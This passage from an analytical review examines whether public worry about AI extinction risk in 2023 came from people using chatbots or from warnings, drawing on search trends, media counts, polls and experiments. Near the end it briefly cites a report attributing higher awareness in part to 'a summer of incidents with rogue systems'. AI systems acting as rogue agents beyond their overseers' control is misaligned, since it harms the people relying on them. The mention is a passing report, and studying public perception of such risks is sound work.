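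In *Super forecasting the technological singularity risks from artificial intelligence*, Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022) explain that the tool scales its figures to the highest point on the chart, which becomes 100, so it doesn't show how many searches people made. A value of 50 means half as much interest as at the peak, and 0 means too little data. Using worldwide figures from February 2021, they got 61 for AI, 73 for cybersecurity and 3 for cyber risk, and they note that the results change with the region selected.

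Suppose people searched for "ChatGPT" 50 million times in its busiest week of 2023 and for "AI extinction" 20,000 times in its busiest week (these numbers are invented). If you chart each phrase separately, both reach 100, which could mislead a careless reader into thinking the public was as interested in extinction as in ChatGPT. If you chart them together, the line for "AI extinction" stays at or near zero all year, so you couldn't see it double in the week of the May statement. Separate charts show when interest in each phrase peaked, but you need a joint chart to see which phrase people searched for more.

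Neither chart shows why people searched. Someone who typed "will AI kill us" in June may have just read about the May statement, had an eerie conversation with Bing's chatbot, or been writing a school essay. Searches for "ChatGPT" are even harder to interpret, because many people search for the name to get to the website. Wikipedia's page views are actual counts, which removes the scaling problem, but people may have read its article on existential risk for any of the same reasons.

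*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. The number roughly doubled each month and kept rising into March, so the surge in coverage was well under way before the pause letter. Coverage in those months was mostly about a new product, although the Bing story had begun to change the tone.

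Language about danger rose from 1.76% of AI coverage before ChatGPT's release to 2.19% after it, a modest increase of about a quarter, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). The paper used software to find words that bring a dangerous situation to mind, such as "risk", "harm" and "safe". Vague references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" also became more common. A newspaper that printed three times as many articles about AI, with a quarter more of this language in each, would have exposed its readers to almost four times as much of it. This extra exposure matters if people count repeated warnings as new ones, as many did in laboratory experiments.

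*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish press articles on AI by the kind of risk they argued about and found that the number of articles rose markedly from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition, increased most, while those about long-term risks rose only modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. Swedish newspapers may differ from American or British ones, but the finding casts some doubt on the idea that readers everywhere saw large numbers of stories about extinction.

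*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) classified posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. In the early period, 1.9% of posts dealt with societal collapse or existential threats, compared with 5.6% that made predictions about AI's future abilities and 2.3% that raised ethical, legal or copyright concerns. Heavy use evidently did not make catastrophe a major topic on the forum. But its members were enthusiasts, and people whom ChatGPT had badly frightened had less reason to join.

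## Polls comparing users and non-users of AI tools in 2023

If people became worried about AI because they had tried it, users should have been more worried than non-users. Two polling companies collected data on this from Americans in the first eleven days of April 2023, while the pause letter was still in the news. YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were far more worried about human extinction than people who never used them. Morning Consult found a much smaller difference, which almost disappears after excluding people who had no opinion.

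### YouGov's 26-point gap

YouGov interviewed 1,000 adult citizens online on 7–11 April. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the own-use explanation.

Frequent AI users were not more worried than non-users about every threat. YouGov also asked about eight other causes of extinction, and frequent users and people who never used AI were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity (70% and 69%). This makes it less likely that frequent users were just more anxious people, or people who tick "concerned" whatever the question.

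However, the nuclear question is a poor test of whether age explains why frequent users worry more about AI. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%), but the two groups worried equally about nuclear weapons. If frequent users differed only in being younger, they would still be more worried about AI and no more worried about nuclear war. The age gap in concern about extinction from climate change, asteroids and alien invasion was about as large as the gap for AI. YouGov says that people who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other causes, but gives no figures. A large gap between users and non-users on asteroids would suggest that something other than first-hand use, such as age, contributes to the gap on AI, since people don't learn about asteroid risk from using a chatbot.

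Frequent users tended to be younger. YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023), from late January, found that 38% of people under 30 used AI tools somewhat or very often, compared with 36% of those aged 30 to 44, 12% of those aged 45 to 64 and 11% of those aged 65 and over. If these shares still held in April, concern fell steadily with age, and AI use had no effect on concern, about 51% of frequent users and 43% of people who never used AI would have been concerned. If people aged 30 to 44 were instead as worried as the under-30s, the gap would be about 10 points. Age therefore probably accounts for 7 to 10 points of the 26-point gap.

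The estimate of the gap is also imprecise. If use was as common in April as in January, YouGov was comparing about 230 frequent users with about 320 people who never used AI, so the true gap could be between 16 and 36 points, allowing for sampling error alone.

It is also unclear how many of the frequent users had tried a chatbot. In January, 23% of adults said they used AI tools somewhat or very often, but only about 6% had used ChatGPT to generate text. The others were presumably thinking of voice assistants, photo editors or translation software. Many more people had probably tried ChatGPT by April, but some of the 63% may still have had no first-hand experience of it. The January survey also found that about 18% of adults had not used ChatGPT themselves but had seen text it wrote for someone else, about three times the share who had used it.

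### Morning Consult's counts

Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults on 3–6 April how concerned they were that AI could "pose an existential threat to humans". Among people who used an AI application at least once a week, 70% were concerned, compared with 60% of those who had not used one in the past month. The published tables give the number of respondents behind each percentage, so readers can trace the 10-point difference.

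| Use in the past month | People | Concerned | Unconcerned | No opinion | Concerned, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 355 | 249 (70%) | 87 (25%) | 19 (5%) | 74% |
| Less than weekly | 377 | 248 (66%) | 101 (27%) | 28 (7%) | 71% |
| Not at all | 1,471 | 887 (60%) | 336 (23%) | 247 (17%) | 73% |

Non-users were about three times as likely as weekly users to have no opinion. Among people with an opinion, use made practically no difference. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap could be up to about seven points in favour of the users or four points in favour of the non-users, but not 26 points.

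Leaving out people without an opinion could hide an effect of using AI tools. Someone who had never thought about AI might try ChatGPT, form a view and become worried. If many people did this, the number of worried people could rise without changing the balance of opinion among those who had one. But reading about AI in the newspaper or seeing a friend's screenshot could equally move someone from no opinion to worry.

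Of the 1,385 people who were concerned about AI, 887 (64%) had not used any AI application in the past month. Non-users made up 67% of the whole sample, so they were only slightly under-represented in the concerned group. This result is close to what the alarm explanation predicts. However, it doesn't show who became concerned in 2023, since many Americans had been worried about AI for years.

Users were also more likely to have an opinion on whether to pause the development of advanced AI. Only 8% of weekly users were undecided, against 30% of non-users. Weekly users were more likely both to support a pause (64% against 52%) and to oppose one (28% against 18%). Among people with an opinion, non-users were somewhat more in favour of a pause (75% against 69%). YouGov also found that frequent users were more likely than Americans overall to oppose a pause and much less likely to be unsure.

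### Having heard about AI

Morning Consult also asked people how much they had seen, read or heard about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do any task a human can. Half of weekly users had heard a lot, compared with 7% of non-users.

Awareness of AGI or the singularity made a bigger difference to concern than use did. Of the 1,362 people who were aware of either, 70.9% were concerned about an existential threat, compared with 49.9% of everyone else. This 21-point gap is twice the gap between weekly users and non-users.

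Awareness could also account for nearly all of the user gap. About 93% of weekly users were aware of AGI or the singularity, compared with 49% of non-users. If awareness were the only thing that affected concern, the share of each group that was concerned would be:

weekly users: 0.93 × 70.9% + 0.07 × 49.9% = 69.4%

non-users: 0.49 × 70.9% + 0.51 × 49.9% = 60.2%

Morning Consult found 70% and 60%. The reverse calculation gives a very different result. If only use affected concern, people aware of these ideas would have been about 3 points more concerned than people who were not, but the actual difference was 21 points.

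The figures suggest that users were more worried about an existential threat mainly because they had heard more about AI, but the calculation can't show why they had heard more. Some people may have had an impressive session with ChatGPT, then started reading about AI and learned what AGI is. In that case, using ChatGPT would partly explain their worry, because it led them to learn more about AI. Others may have read about AGI first and tried ChatGPT because of it.

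### Concern about the AI of the day

Users stood out more when Morning Consult asked about the current state of AI. Forty percent of weekly users were very concerned about it, compared with 18% of non-users. The gap was only slightly smaller among people with an opinion (41% against 23%). In that group, however, weekly users were hardly more likely than non-users to be at least somewhat concerned (69% against 66%).

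This pattern favors the own-use explanation, because users and non-users differed more on the question that using a chatbot can help answer. The translator who watched GPT-4 draft her contract had good reason to go from somewhat to very concerned about AI as it was in April 2023.

But weekly users were an unusual group. The 465 men who identified as Democrats were about a fifth of Morning Consult's sample and about half of its weekly users. Democratic men were also among the people most likely to be very concerned about the current state of AI, at 37%. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 39% used AI weekly and 40% were very concerned, compared with 11% and 22% of people without a college degree.

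Repeating the awareness calculation for other characteristics shows how much such differences matter. For education, this means assuming that concern depends only on education level, then working out how concerned users and non-users would be given the education levels in each group. The table shows the gap in concern, in percentage points, that each characteristic would produce by itself.

| Characteristic | Gap in concern about an existential threat | Gap in being very concerned about AI's current state |
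|---|---|---|
| Actual gap between weekly users and non-users | 10 | 22 |
| Age | 0 | 1 |
| Sex and party together | 3 | 7 |
| Education | 2 | 4 |
| Household income | 2 | 3 |
| Having heard about AGI or the singularity | 9 | 6 |

No single characteristic explains more than a third of the gap in concern about the current state of AI. Together they add up to 21 points, almost the whole gap, but this total counts many people more than once, because the well-paid, the well-educated and the well-informed are often the same people. Each characteristic's share also includes some of the effect of use. If postgraduates were very concerned because they used GPT-4 at work, their concern would appear in the table as an effect of education. These characteristics therefore probably explain less than 21 points of the gap, and use may explain a fair part of the rest.

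Online polls may exaggerate the link between use and strong concern. Some people answer quickly and choose the first or strongest option each time, so they would appear both as heavy users of AI and as very concerned about it. A few dozen of them among 355 weekly users would distort the result.

### Why the two polls disagree

Non-users in Morning Consult's poll were much more likely to be worried than those in YouGov's (60% against 37%), while users in the two polls gave fairly similar answers (70% against 63%). The main question is therefore why non-users' answers differed so much.

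The companies defined users differently, but this explains little. YouGov compared frequent users with people who never used AI, who made up about a third of adults in January. Morning Consult's non-users were two-thirds of adults and must have included many people whom YouGov would have counted as using AI occasionally. Based on the January shares, about 41% of everyone in YouGov's poll who was not a frequent user would have been concerned, which still leaves a gap of 22 points.

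People without an opinion can't explain it either. If they were as common among YouGov's users and non-users as among Morning Consult's, excluding them would reduce YouGov's gap only to about 22 points.

Age probably explains more. Morning Consult found no age split on the existential threat question, with 62% to 65% concerned in each of four age groups, so users being younger could not produce a gap between users and non-users there. This does not explain why older people were so much less worried in YouGov's poll.

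The questionnaires may explain the difference. Before asking about concern, Morning Consult told all respondents that some technology companies had claimed their AI showed signs of AGI, and that a group "including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak" had called for a pause until people could be confident that the risks were manageable. Non-users who had missed the pause letter therefore learned about it just before saying how worried they were, while users were more likely to have heard already. If this caused the difference, it is good evidence for the alarm explanation, because one sentence about famous people calling for a pause would have raised non-users' concern most of the way to the users' level.

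YouGov's results count against this reading. It found 46% concerned both in its poll of 3 April, when people read about the pause letter before the extinction question, and in its poll of 7–11 April, when they did not. Wording might matter more. "Existential threat" is vaguer than "the end of the human race", and someone who thinks AI could ruin the economy or democracy might agree that it poses an existential threat without expecting anyone to die. Morning Consult also asked about AGI, the singularity, independent action and sentience immediately beforehand, which may have made people more worried. It isn't possible to tell from the two polls how much each difference contributed.

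### What users and non-users have in common

Even if every poll had found the same gap between users and non-users, the gap could have several causes. One is age, whose effect depends on the question. Younger Americans were more worried about extinction in YouGov's poll, but less worried about AI in general. In January, 27% of people under 30 thought AI-written text would be bad for society, compared with 48% of those aged 65 and over. Because users are younger, they should appear more worried about extinction and less worried about everyday AI in a simple comparison, even if using a chatbot had no effect on anyone.

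Education also affects views of AI differently depending on the topic. In its August 2023 survey, Pew Research Center found that college graduates were more likely than other adults to say that AI helps doctors provide good care (46% against 32%), but also that it hurts people's privacy (59% against 50%). Partly because users of AI tools are better educated, a poll on medicine would probably find them more positive than non-users, and a poll on privacy might find them less positive.

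People also choose whether to try AI, and this self-selection can hide or exaggerate the worry that use causes. If early users were already calmer than other people, comparing them with non-users would hide some of that worry. But people who already think AI is powerful may be both keener to try ChatGPT and more worried about extinction. Users would then be more worried than non-users even if using it had not affected their concern. Some people must also have opened ChatGPT in April because the news had alarmed them.

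An adjusted estimate could separate these possibilities better by comparing users with non-users of the same age, sex, education and so on. Researchers usually make such estimates with regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. This requires each person's answers, because Morning Consult's published tables break down concern by use and by awareness, but not by both at once. An adjusted estimate could also test the mixed explanation, which predicts that users were more worried mainly if they had also heard the warnings.

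Researchers would have to decide whether to adjust for how much people had heard about AI. If news coverage led people both to try ChatGPT and to worry, not adjusting would exaggerate the effect of using ChatGPT on worry. If using ChatGPT led people to follow the news, adjusting would remove part of that effect. A single survey cannot show whether people first used ChatGPT or followed news about AI.

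A survey by Lee and colleagues comes close to separating use of ChatGPT from knowledge of it. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026), the survey found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. This agrees with Morning Consult's awareness figures and fits poorly with the idea that use by itself made people worried. The survey does not show that use reassured people, however, because a user can recognise ChatGPT's benefits and still be alarmed by what it can do.

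Surveys of the same people at different times would be better still. Pew Research Center surveyed members of its standing panel about concern in December 2022 and August 2023 and about ChatGPT use in July 2023. Some people probably took part in all three surveys, so Pew could compare how much concern rose among members who had tried ChatGPT and members who had not. The sample of users would be small. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023) shows that only 1,895 people answered the question about ever using ChatGPT, and about 450 of them said yes.

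### Other polls from 2023

Awareness had the opposite effect in Pew's August survey, where people who had heard a lot about AI were 11 points less likely than those who had heard a little to be more concerned than excited. The difference had been 8 points the previous December. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and 15% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 8% of those who had heard a little. A programmer who is both thrilled and frightened by GPT-4 would count as having mixed feelings in Pew's survey and as very concerned in Morning Consult's. Users may therefore seem less worried in polls that also ask about excitement than in polls that ask only about worry.

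The AI Literacy Lab at Northeastern University surveyed 1,001 American adults for *How Americans see AI* (2023). About 31% had used ChatGPT, Bard or a similar text generator. Asked for their view "based on what I've seen in the media", 45% agreed that AI could extinguish humanity, close to YouGov's figure for concern. Because the question's wording already attributed people's views to the media, the answers can't show where people got the idea.

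The AI Literacy Lab also asked users how human the chatbots seemed. Of these users, 4% thought the responses were indistinguishable from a human's, and another 23% thought they were seldom easy to tell apart. Most of the rest said they could always or sometimes tell easily. Many of these people had little experience, since 45% of those who used any generative AI, including image generators, did so once a month or less. If people were worried because humanlike text awed them, this could explain the concern of only a minority of users. Users might still be impressed by how fast a chatbot writes or how much it knows, even if its answers sound like a machine's.

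The news site The Verge polled more than 2,000 American adults in April 2023. About a third had used AI tools such as ChatGPT, according to OODA Loop, and 38% were worried that AI could wipe out human civilisation, according to HealthExec's *Anxiety edging out excitement over our AI-everywhere future*. HealthExec also quoted The Verge's writers as saying that "the definition of an AI tool is extremely fuzzy", because companies were adding AI features to products people already used. YouGov's question about AI tools has the same problem, which may help explain why YouGov found so many frequent users as early as January.

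In Britain, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,000 adults in March 2023, when the pause letter was at most a few days old. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports that 32% had used ChatGPT, rising to 46% of those under 35. About 21% put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years at 10% or more, while around half put it below 1%. The mood was still fairly cheerful, with 46% saying they were curious about AI and only 17% saying they were scared.

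Dupont and colleagues found that 62% of Britons wanted a new government agency to regulate AI. A majority supported this regardless of whether they had used ChatGPT or what they thought about the risk of extinction. Supporting a regulator doesn't necessarily mean being worried about AI, since people also want regulators for medicines they are happy to take. But if trying ChatGPT had transformed people's views of AI, one might expect users and non-users to disagree on such a basic question.

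### Has the gap changed since 2023?

YouGov surveyed 1,110 American adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were concerned that AI might end the human race, ten points fewer than in April 2023. Concern remained higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49%.

This 13-point difference is between people with different levels of knowledge about AI, and the difference between users and non-users may not be the same. People who say they know a great deal about AI probably use it a lot, but by 2024 many weekly users would not have described themselves that way. Knowledge also seems to go with concern more consistently than use does. It did in Morning Consult's poll and in the study by Lee and colleagues, although Pew's comparison of concern with excitement gave the opposite result.

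Comparing users with non-users has become harder as AI use has spread. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of American adults had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, and that concern about AI still exceeded excitement. With use this common, users are no longer mostly young enthusiasts, and the remaining non-users include people who avoid AI because they dislike it. If non-users were more worried than users in 2026, that could be because worried people had avoided AI, so it would not show that using AI had reduced anyone's worry.

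In August 2025, Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans who were probably more familiar with AI tools than the average adult. After two more years of public use since 2023, participants were widely aware of faults they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how companies build the systems, such as how they collect data.

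## Experiments on trying chatbots and on reading warnings

Researchers can avoid the self-selection that makes the April 2023 polls hard to interpret by deciding who uses a chatbot, or by surveying the same people before and after they use one. Several have done so, but hardly any asked about extinction.

### A classroom in Palermo

In *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits*, Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues (2023) described a two-hour workshop for 21 students aged 16 to 18 at a high school in Palermo, Sicily. The students answered a questionnaire, heard a talk about AI, and spent about 20 minutes trying to make ChatGPT act as a personal teacher about democracy. The instructor then explained ChatGPT's limits and showed them how to write better requests, and they tried again.

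Afterwards, the students on average rated AI as less of a threat to jobs, safety and wellbeing (3.73 on a 7-point scale, down from 4.17) and to human identity (3.57, down from 4.08). Both ratings measure general threat, and none of the published results concerns extinction.

The sample is too small to tell us much. Only 20 students gave valid answers on each scale, and the reported significance level (p < 0.05) is compatible with a true fall in the perceived threat to jobs and safety of between almost nothing and nearly 0.9 points. There was also no comparison class, so students who heard the talk without using ChatGPT might have relaxed just as much. Because the workshop was designed to reduce fear of AI, students also had a hint about which answers would please. Their answers about work don't fit together well either. They agreed much less afterwards that AI was causing job losses (4.6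 before, 3.3 after), but they were no more likely to think that AI would leave workers' duties unchanged.

### Professionals who tried ChatGPT in early 2023

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a much stronger experiment, run between 27 January and 21 February 2023, while ChatGPT was still new. They gave 453 college-educated professionals two paid writing tasks like those in their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something.

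Using ChatGPT made people more worried and more hopeful. The ChatGPT group's worry that AI would replace workers in their occupation was 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, so the average person in the ChatGPT group was more worried than about 61% of the comparison group. But optimism that AI would make those workers more productive was 0.38 standard deviations higher, and general optimism about future AI was 0.21 higher. Someone who became both more worried and more hopeful might well have given the same answer as before to Pew's question.

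These figures probably understate the effect of actual use, because only about 80% of the ChatGPT group used it on the second task, and 10% to 20% of the comparison group did too. The assignment therefore changed whether 60% to 70% of people used ChatGPT. If it affected their worry only through use, the effect on those people was between 0.27/0.7 and 0.27/0.6, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Also, a third of participants had already used ChatGPT, whereas Pew found that only 18% of American adults had done so by July.

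Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again after two weeks and after two months, and both times the differences in worry and optimism had disappeared. They interpret the original differences as a short-lived reaction to a first encounter with ChatGPT. In a note, they add that awareness of ChatGPT may have been spreading so fast that the comparison group had caught up. That would fit the own-use explanation much better, since the others would have become just as worried once they too knew the tool. The follow-ups were also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. With fewer than 400 people left after two months, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would usually have gone undetected.

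The two-month survey also bears on the mixed explanation. It must have gone out between late March and late April, when the pause letter was in the news. If warnings mainly alarmed people who had used a chatbot, the former ChatGPT group should have been more worried than the comparison group at that point. But by then 42% of the former ChatGPT group and 27% of the comparison group were using ChatGPT at work each week, so the two groups no longer differed much.

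### Later trials and panels

Later studies mostly found that concern changed little or fell. Their participants used better models than GPT-3.5, and most had known about chatbots for a year or more, so these studies cannot recreate the surprise of early 2023.

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants did creative-thinking tasks with no help, with a language model's answers, or with its guidance. They also answered a question about AI that had the same three options as Pew's. Those who were given the model's answers were slightly more positive about AI, perhaps because they had watched it do the tasks well. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, 110 people each had one counselling chat. Half believed the counsellor was human, and half believed it was an AI. General attitudes to AI barely changed in either group, and no average moved by more than 0.12 of a point.

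Schoolchildren who used ChatGPT-5 in class still feared that AI would take jobs, whereas the Palermo students seemed to lose that fear. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) reports that the schoolchildren were more anxious about AI replacing workers than about learning to use it. Many of the 36 students interviewed had caught ChatGPT inventing facts and said they now used it only on subjects they knew well enough to check. Liking AI was almost unrelated to being anxious about it.

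Panels, which question the same people repeatedly, can follow attitudes for longer than a trial. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. Their negative attitudes to AI rose from 3.45 to 3.54, then fell to 3.17, while their positive attitudes rose from 3.84 to 3.90, then fell to 3.65. They also rated themselves as more dependent on AI, so they seem to have relied on it more while feeling less strongly about it, both positively and negatively. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether using AI caused these changes or whether everyone was getting used to AI.

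Panels also lose people, and the ones who leave may be the most worried. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes yearly interviews about AI in museums that began with 23 people in 2023 and ended with 19 in 2026. Both collection researchers withdrew, and one had been among the strongest opponents of AI. The remaining group would have looked more relaxed even if nobody had changed their mind. Being interviewed every year may also make people think more about AI, or encourage them to tell a neat story about how their views developed.

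Workplace studies tend not to measure concern. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at an American state transportation department before they received Microsoft's Copilot assistant and again in the eighth week, but asked only about acceptance and trust. Employees can come to trust a tool with their emails and still grow more worried about where AI is heading.

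### Three ways to ask about a pause

The effect of other people's warnings is easier to test, since a pollster only has to change the wording of a question. In its poll of 7–11 April 2023, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the pause letter | 57% | 22% |
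| More than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter citing "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The same, with critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

Mentioning the leaders and their fears added four points of support, but the groups were too small to show whether that difference is real. The whole poll had 1,000 respondents, or about 333 for each version. The standard error of the difference between 57% and 61% is:

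√(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333) = 3.8 percentage points

The true effect of mentioning the letter could therefore lie anywhere from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11, so the test rules out only a very large effect. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap of four points or more about three times in ten. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point effect. Many respondents had presumably heard about the letter that week anyway, so responses to the version without it did not show how people would have answered had the letter never existed.

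On 3 April, YouGov asked more than 20,000 people the version of the question that mentioned the technology leaders, and 69% supported a pause. A few days later, 61% supported a pause in response to the same wording, a fall too large to be chance. The news was fresher on 3 April, and people answered the pause question just after one about AI overtaking human intelligence. So timing, question order or the mix of respondents moved support about twice as far as mentioning the 1,000 leaders did.

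Later in April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a milder version, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour and 25% against. It also offered a neutral option, which 20% took, so the raw figures aren't comparable with YouGov's. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause, against 75% for YouGov's version with critics. The softer wording may account for some of the gap, but the two polls also used different panels.

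Mentioning the letter also seems to have had little effect on concern about extinction. Concern was 46% in both April polls, even though only the first mentioned the letter before asking about extinction. The later poll had 1,000 respondents, so the comparison could have missed an effect of about three points. YouGov also changed the later poll in other ways, first asking about the end of humanity in general, listing eight other possible causes, and asking about concern only if people thought AI could end humanity. Some of these changes may have raised concern while others lowered it.

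Naming a danger seems to have affected concern more than naming the people who feared it. Early in the April poll, before any cause came up, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI doing so. It is inconsistent to worry more about extinction from one cause than about extinction in general, so mentioning specific causes must have prompted some of the concern.

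### Articles, headlines and famous names

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested how real news items affected concern about AI. Each of seven groups of 50 Americans read or watched one item and rated their concern about extinction by AI from 0 to 10, before and after. Concern rose in all seven groups. The largest rise, 1.5 points, followed a CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an item from The Economist. An essay in Time that called for shutting AI down raised concern by 1.3 points, and two Fox News items raised it by 0.9 and 0.7.

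Those changes are large, but the design tends to inflate them. Each person answered the same question twice in one session, with only a warning in between, so many could guess what the researchers hoped to find. No control group read something unrelated. With 50 people per item, the differences between items are too small to rank them.

The results are also only a rough test of whether famous names persuade. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets and well-known speakers worked better, but each item had its own speaker, outlet and argument, so their effects can't be separated. One Fox item, which reported an AI "godfather's" view that wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", raised concern less than a seemingly unsigned headline in The Economist. A proper test would show everyone the same warning, with a famous name attached for half of them.

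Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran much larger experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they all read alike. The surveys ran from February to June 2024, a year after the events of 2023.

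Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. On a 10-point scale the rise was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and not statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. People still rated present harms, such as bias and misinformation, as more likely than extinction, and the headlines did not consistently lower their ratings of those harms.

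The experiment bears less on the alarm explanation than its size suggests. The question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a catastrophe, and someone can rate AI as more capable without being more worried about it. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from simply being reminded of AI.

Advocacy groups have also tested such messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) combined a review of opinion research with a message test on 1,063 people. They concluded that talk of extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships, raise concern more. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between extinction stories and their own lives. If they are right, the warnings of May 2023 were poorly suited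 to spreading general concern, although the earlier worries about jobs were well suited to it.

These tests concern what experts and newspapers told people, but a cascade also depends on how worried other people seem to be. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while the actual share was about 9%. People overestimated the share, but most still thought that only a minority held this view, so anyone following the majority on this question would have stayed calm.

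### Warnings and use together

The mixed explanation predicts that warnings work better on people who have used a chatbot. Neither Noy and Zhang's experiment, which included no warnings, nor Hoes and Gilardi's, which included no chatbot use, tests this. The closest study, *Safety Nudges* (2026), showed people warnings while they were using a chatbot. Participants then judged the chatbot's answers to be less consistently correct and became more cautious in the moment, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. Thirteen said their view of chatbots' trustworthiness was the same as when they started. The warnings concerned the conversation on the screen, so the study provides little evidence of how a user would react to a letter about extinction.

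A direct test would need four groups: one that uses a chatbot, one that reads warnings, one that does both and one that does neither. About 800 people in total would give an 80% chance of detecting that warnings raise worry by 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting that this effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger among people who have just used a chatbot would take about four times as many.

### Comparing the two effects

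The measured effects of one session and one set of headlines are of broadly similar size, though they concern different worries.

| Study | Exposure | Outcome | Change | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theophilou and colleagues | Talk and ChatGPT exercises, 2023 | General threat | −0.44 of a point on a 7-point scale | Not measured |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT for one work task, 2023 | Worry about jobs in own occupation | +0.27 standard deviations | Gone after two weeks |
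| Existential Risk Observatory | One news item, 2023 | Extinction concern | +0.7 to +1.5 points on a 0–10 scale | Not measured |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines, 2024 | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 points on a 5-point scale | Not measured |

If answers in Hoes and Gilardi had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be typical of a 5-point scale, their headlines had an effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Pew's rise from 38% to 52% is a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations, assuming that concern follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.2 on the whole public would take 38% to about 46%, or eight of the fourteen points. An effect of 0.4 would add about 16 points among ChatGPT users, but only about three points nationally, or about five with Morning Consult's broader count of users. This rough estimate treats worry about jobs and beliefs about catastrophe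 as equivalent to the general concern Pew measured, ignores the optimism that use also produced, and assumes that neither effect faded. But it shows how warnings could have raised concern more than use did without being more persuasive, since they could reach people who had never opened a chatbot.

Reading headlines once in a survey is a poor substitute for following several months of news. A survey may exaggerate the effect of one article, because participants are paid to read the headlines and have no friends present to dismiss the warning. Outside a survey, people also see the same warning repeatedly, and the urn experiments suggest that many would count each repeat as new information. Participants in 2024 had already lived through the coverage of 2023, so five more headlines may have added less than the first five did. Warnings can also change what newspapers cover. The review *Anthropomorphism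 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the headline experiments leave open how talk of existential risk affects institutions and their agendas.

The Existential Risk Observatory's figures show how much the effect of exposure in a survey can differ from that of everyday news coverage. Within minutes, one item made between 30% and 52% of participants more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Yet the share who named AI before seeing anything rose only from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, a period that included the Bing story, GPT-4 and the pause letter. If a single article had the same effect outside a survey and the effect lasted, the April figure should have been far higher. In 2026, the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported much higher awareness and tentatively attributed the latest rise to faster progress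 in AI, a summer of incidents with rogue systems, and heavy media coverage.

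## What users and researchers said had changed their minds

Many people who became worried about AI in 2023 explained why, and a few well-known researchers did so at length. Some said they were swayed by something a program had done, some by an argument, and some by other people's opinions. The best-known accounts mostly combine a program's behavior with an argument, and the program was often not ChatGPT.

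### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he changed his mind about the danger partly because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. This shocked him, and he concluded that digital intelligence might be better than human intelligence. The interview took place just after the New York Times announced that he was leaving Google. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* adds a second turning point. Hinton saw that thousands of copies of the same network can run at once and immediately share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly, in sentences.

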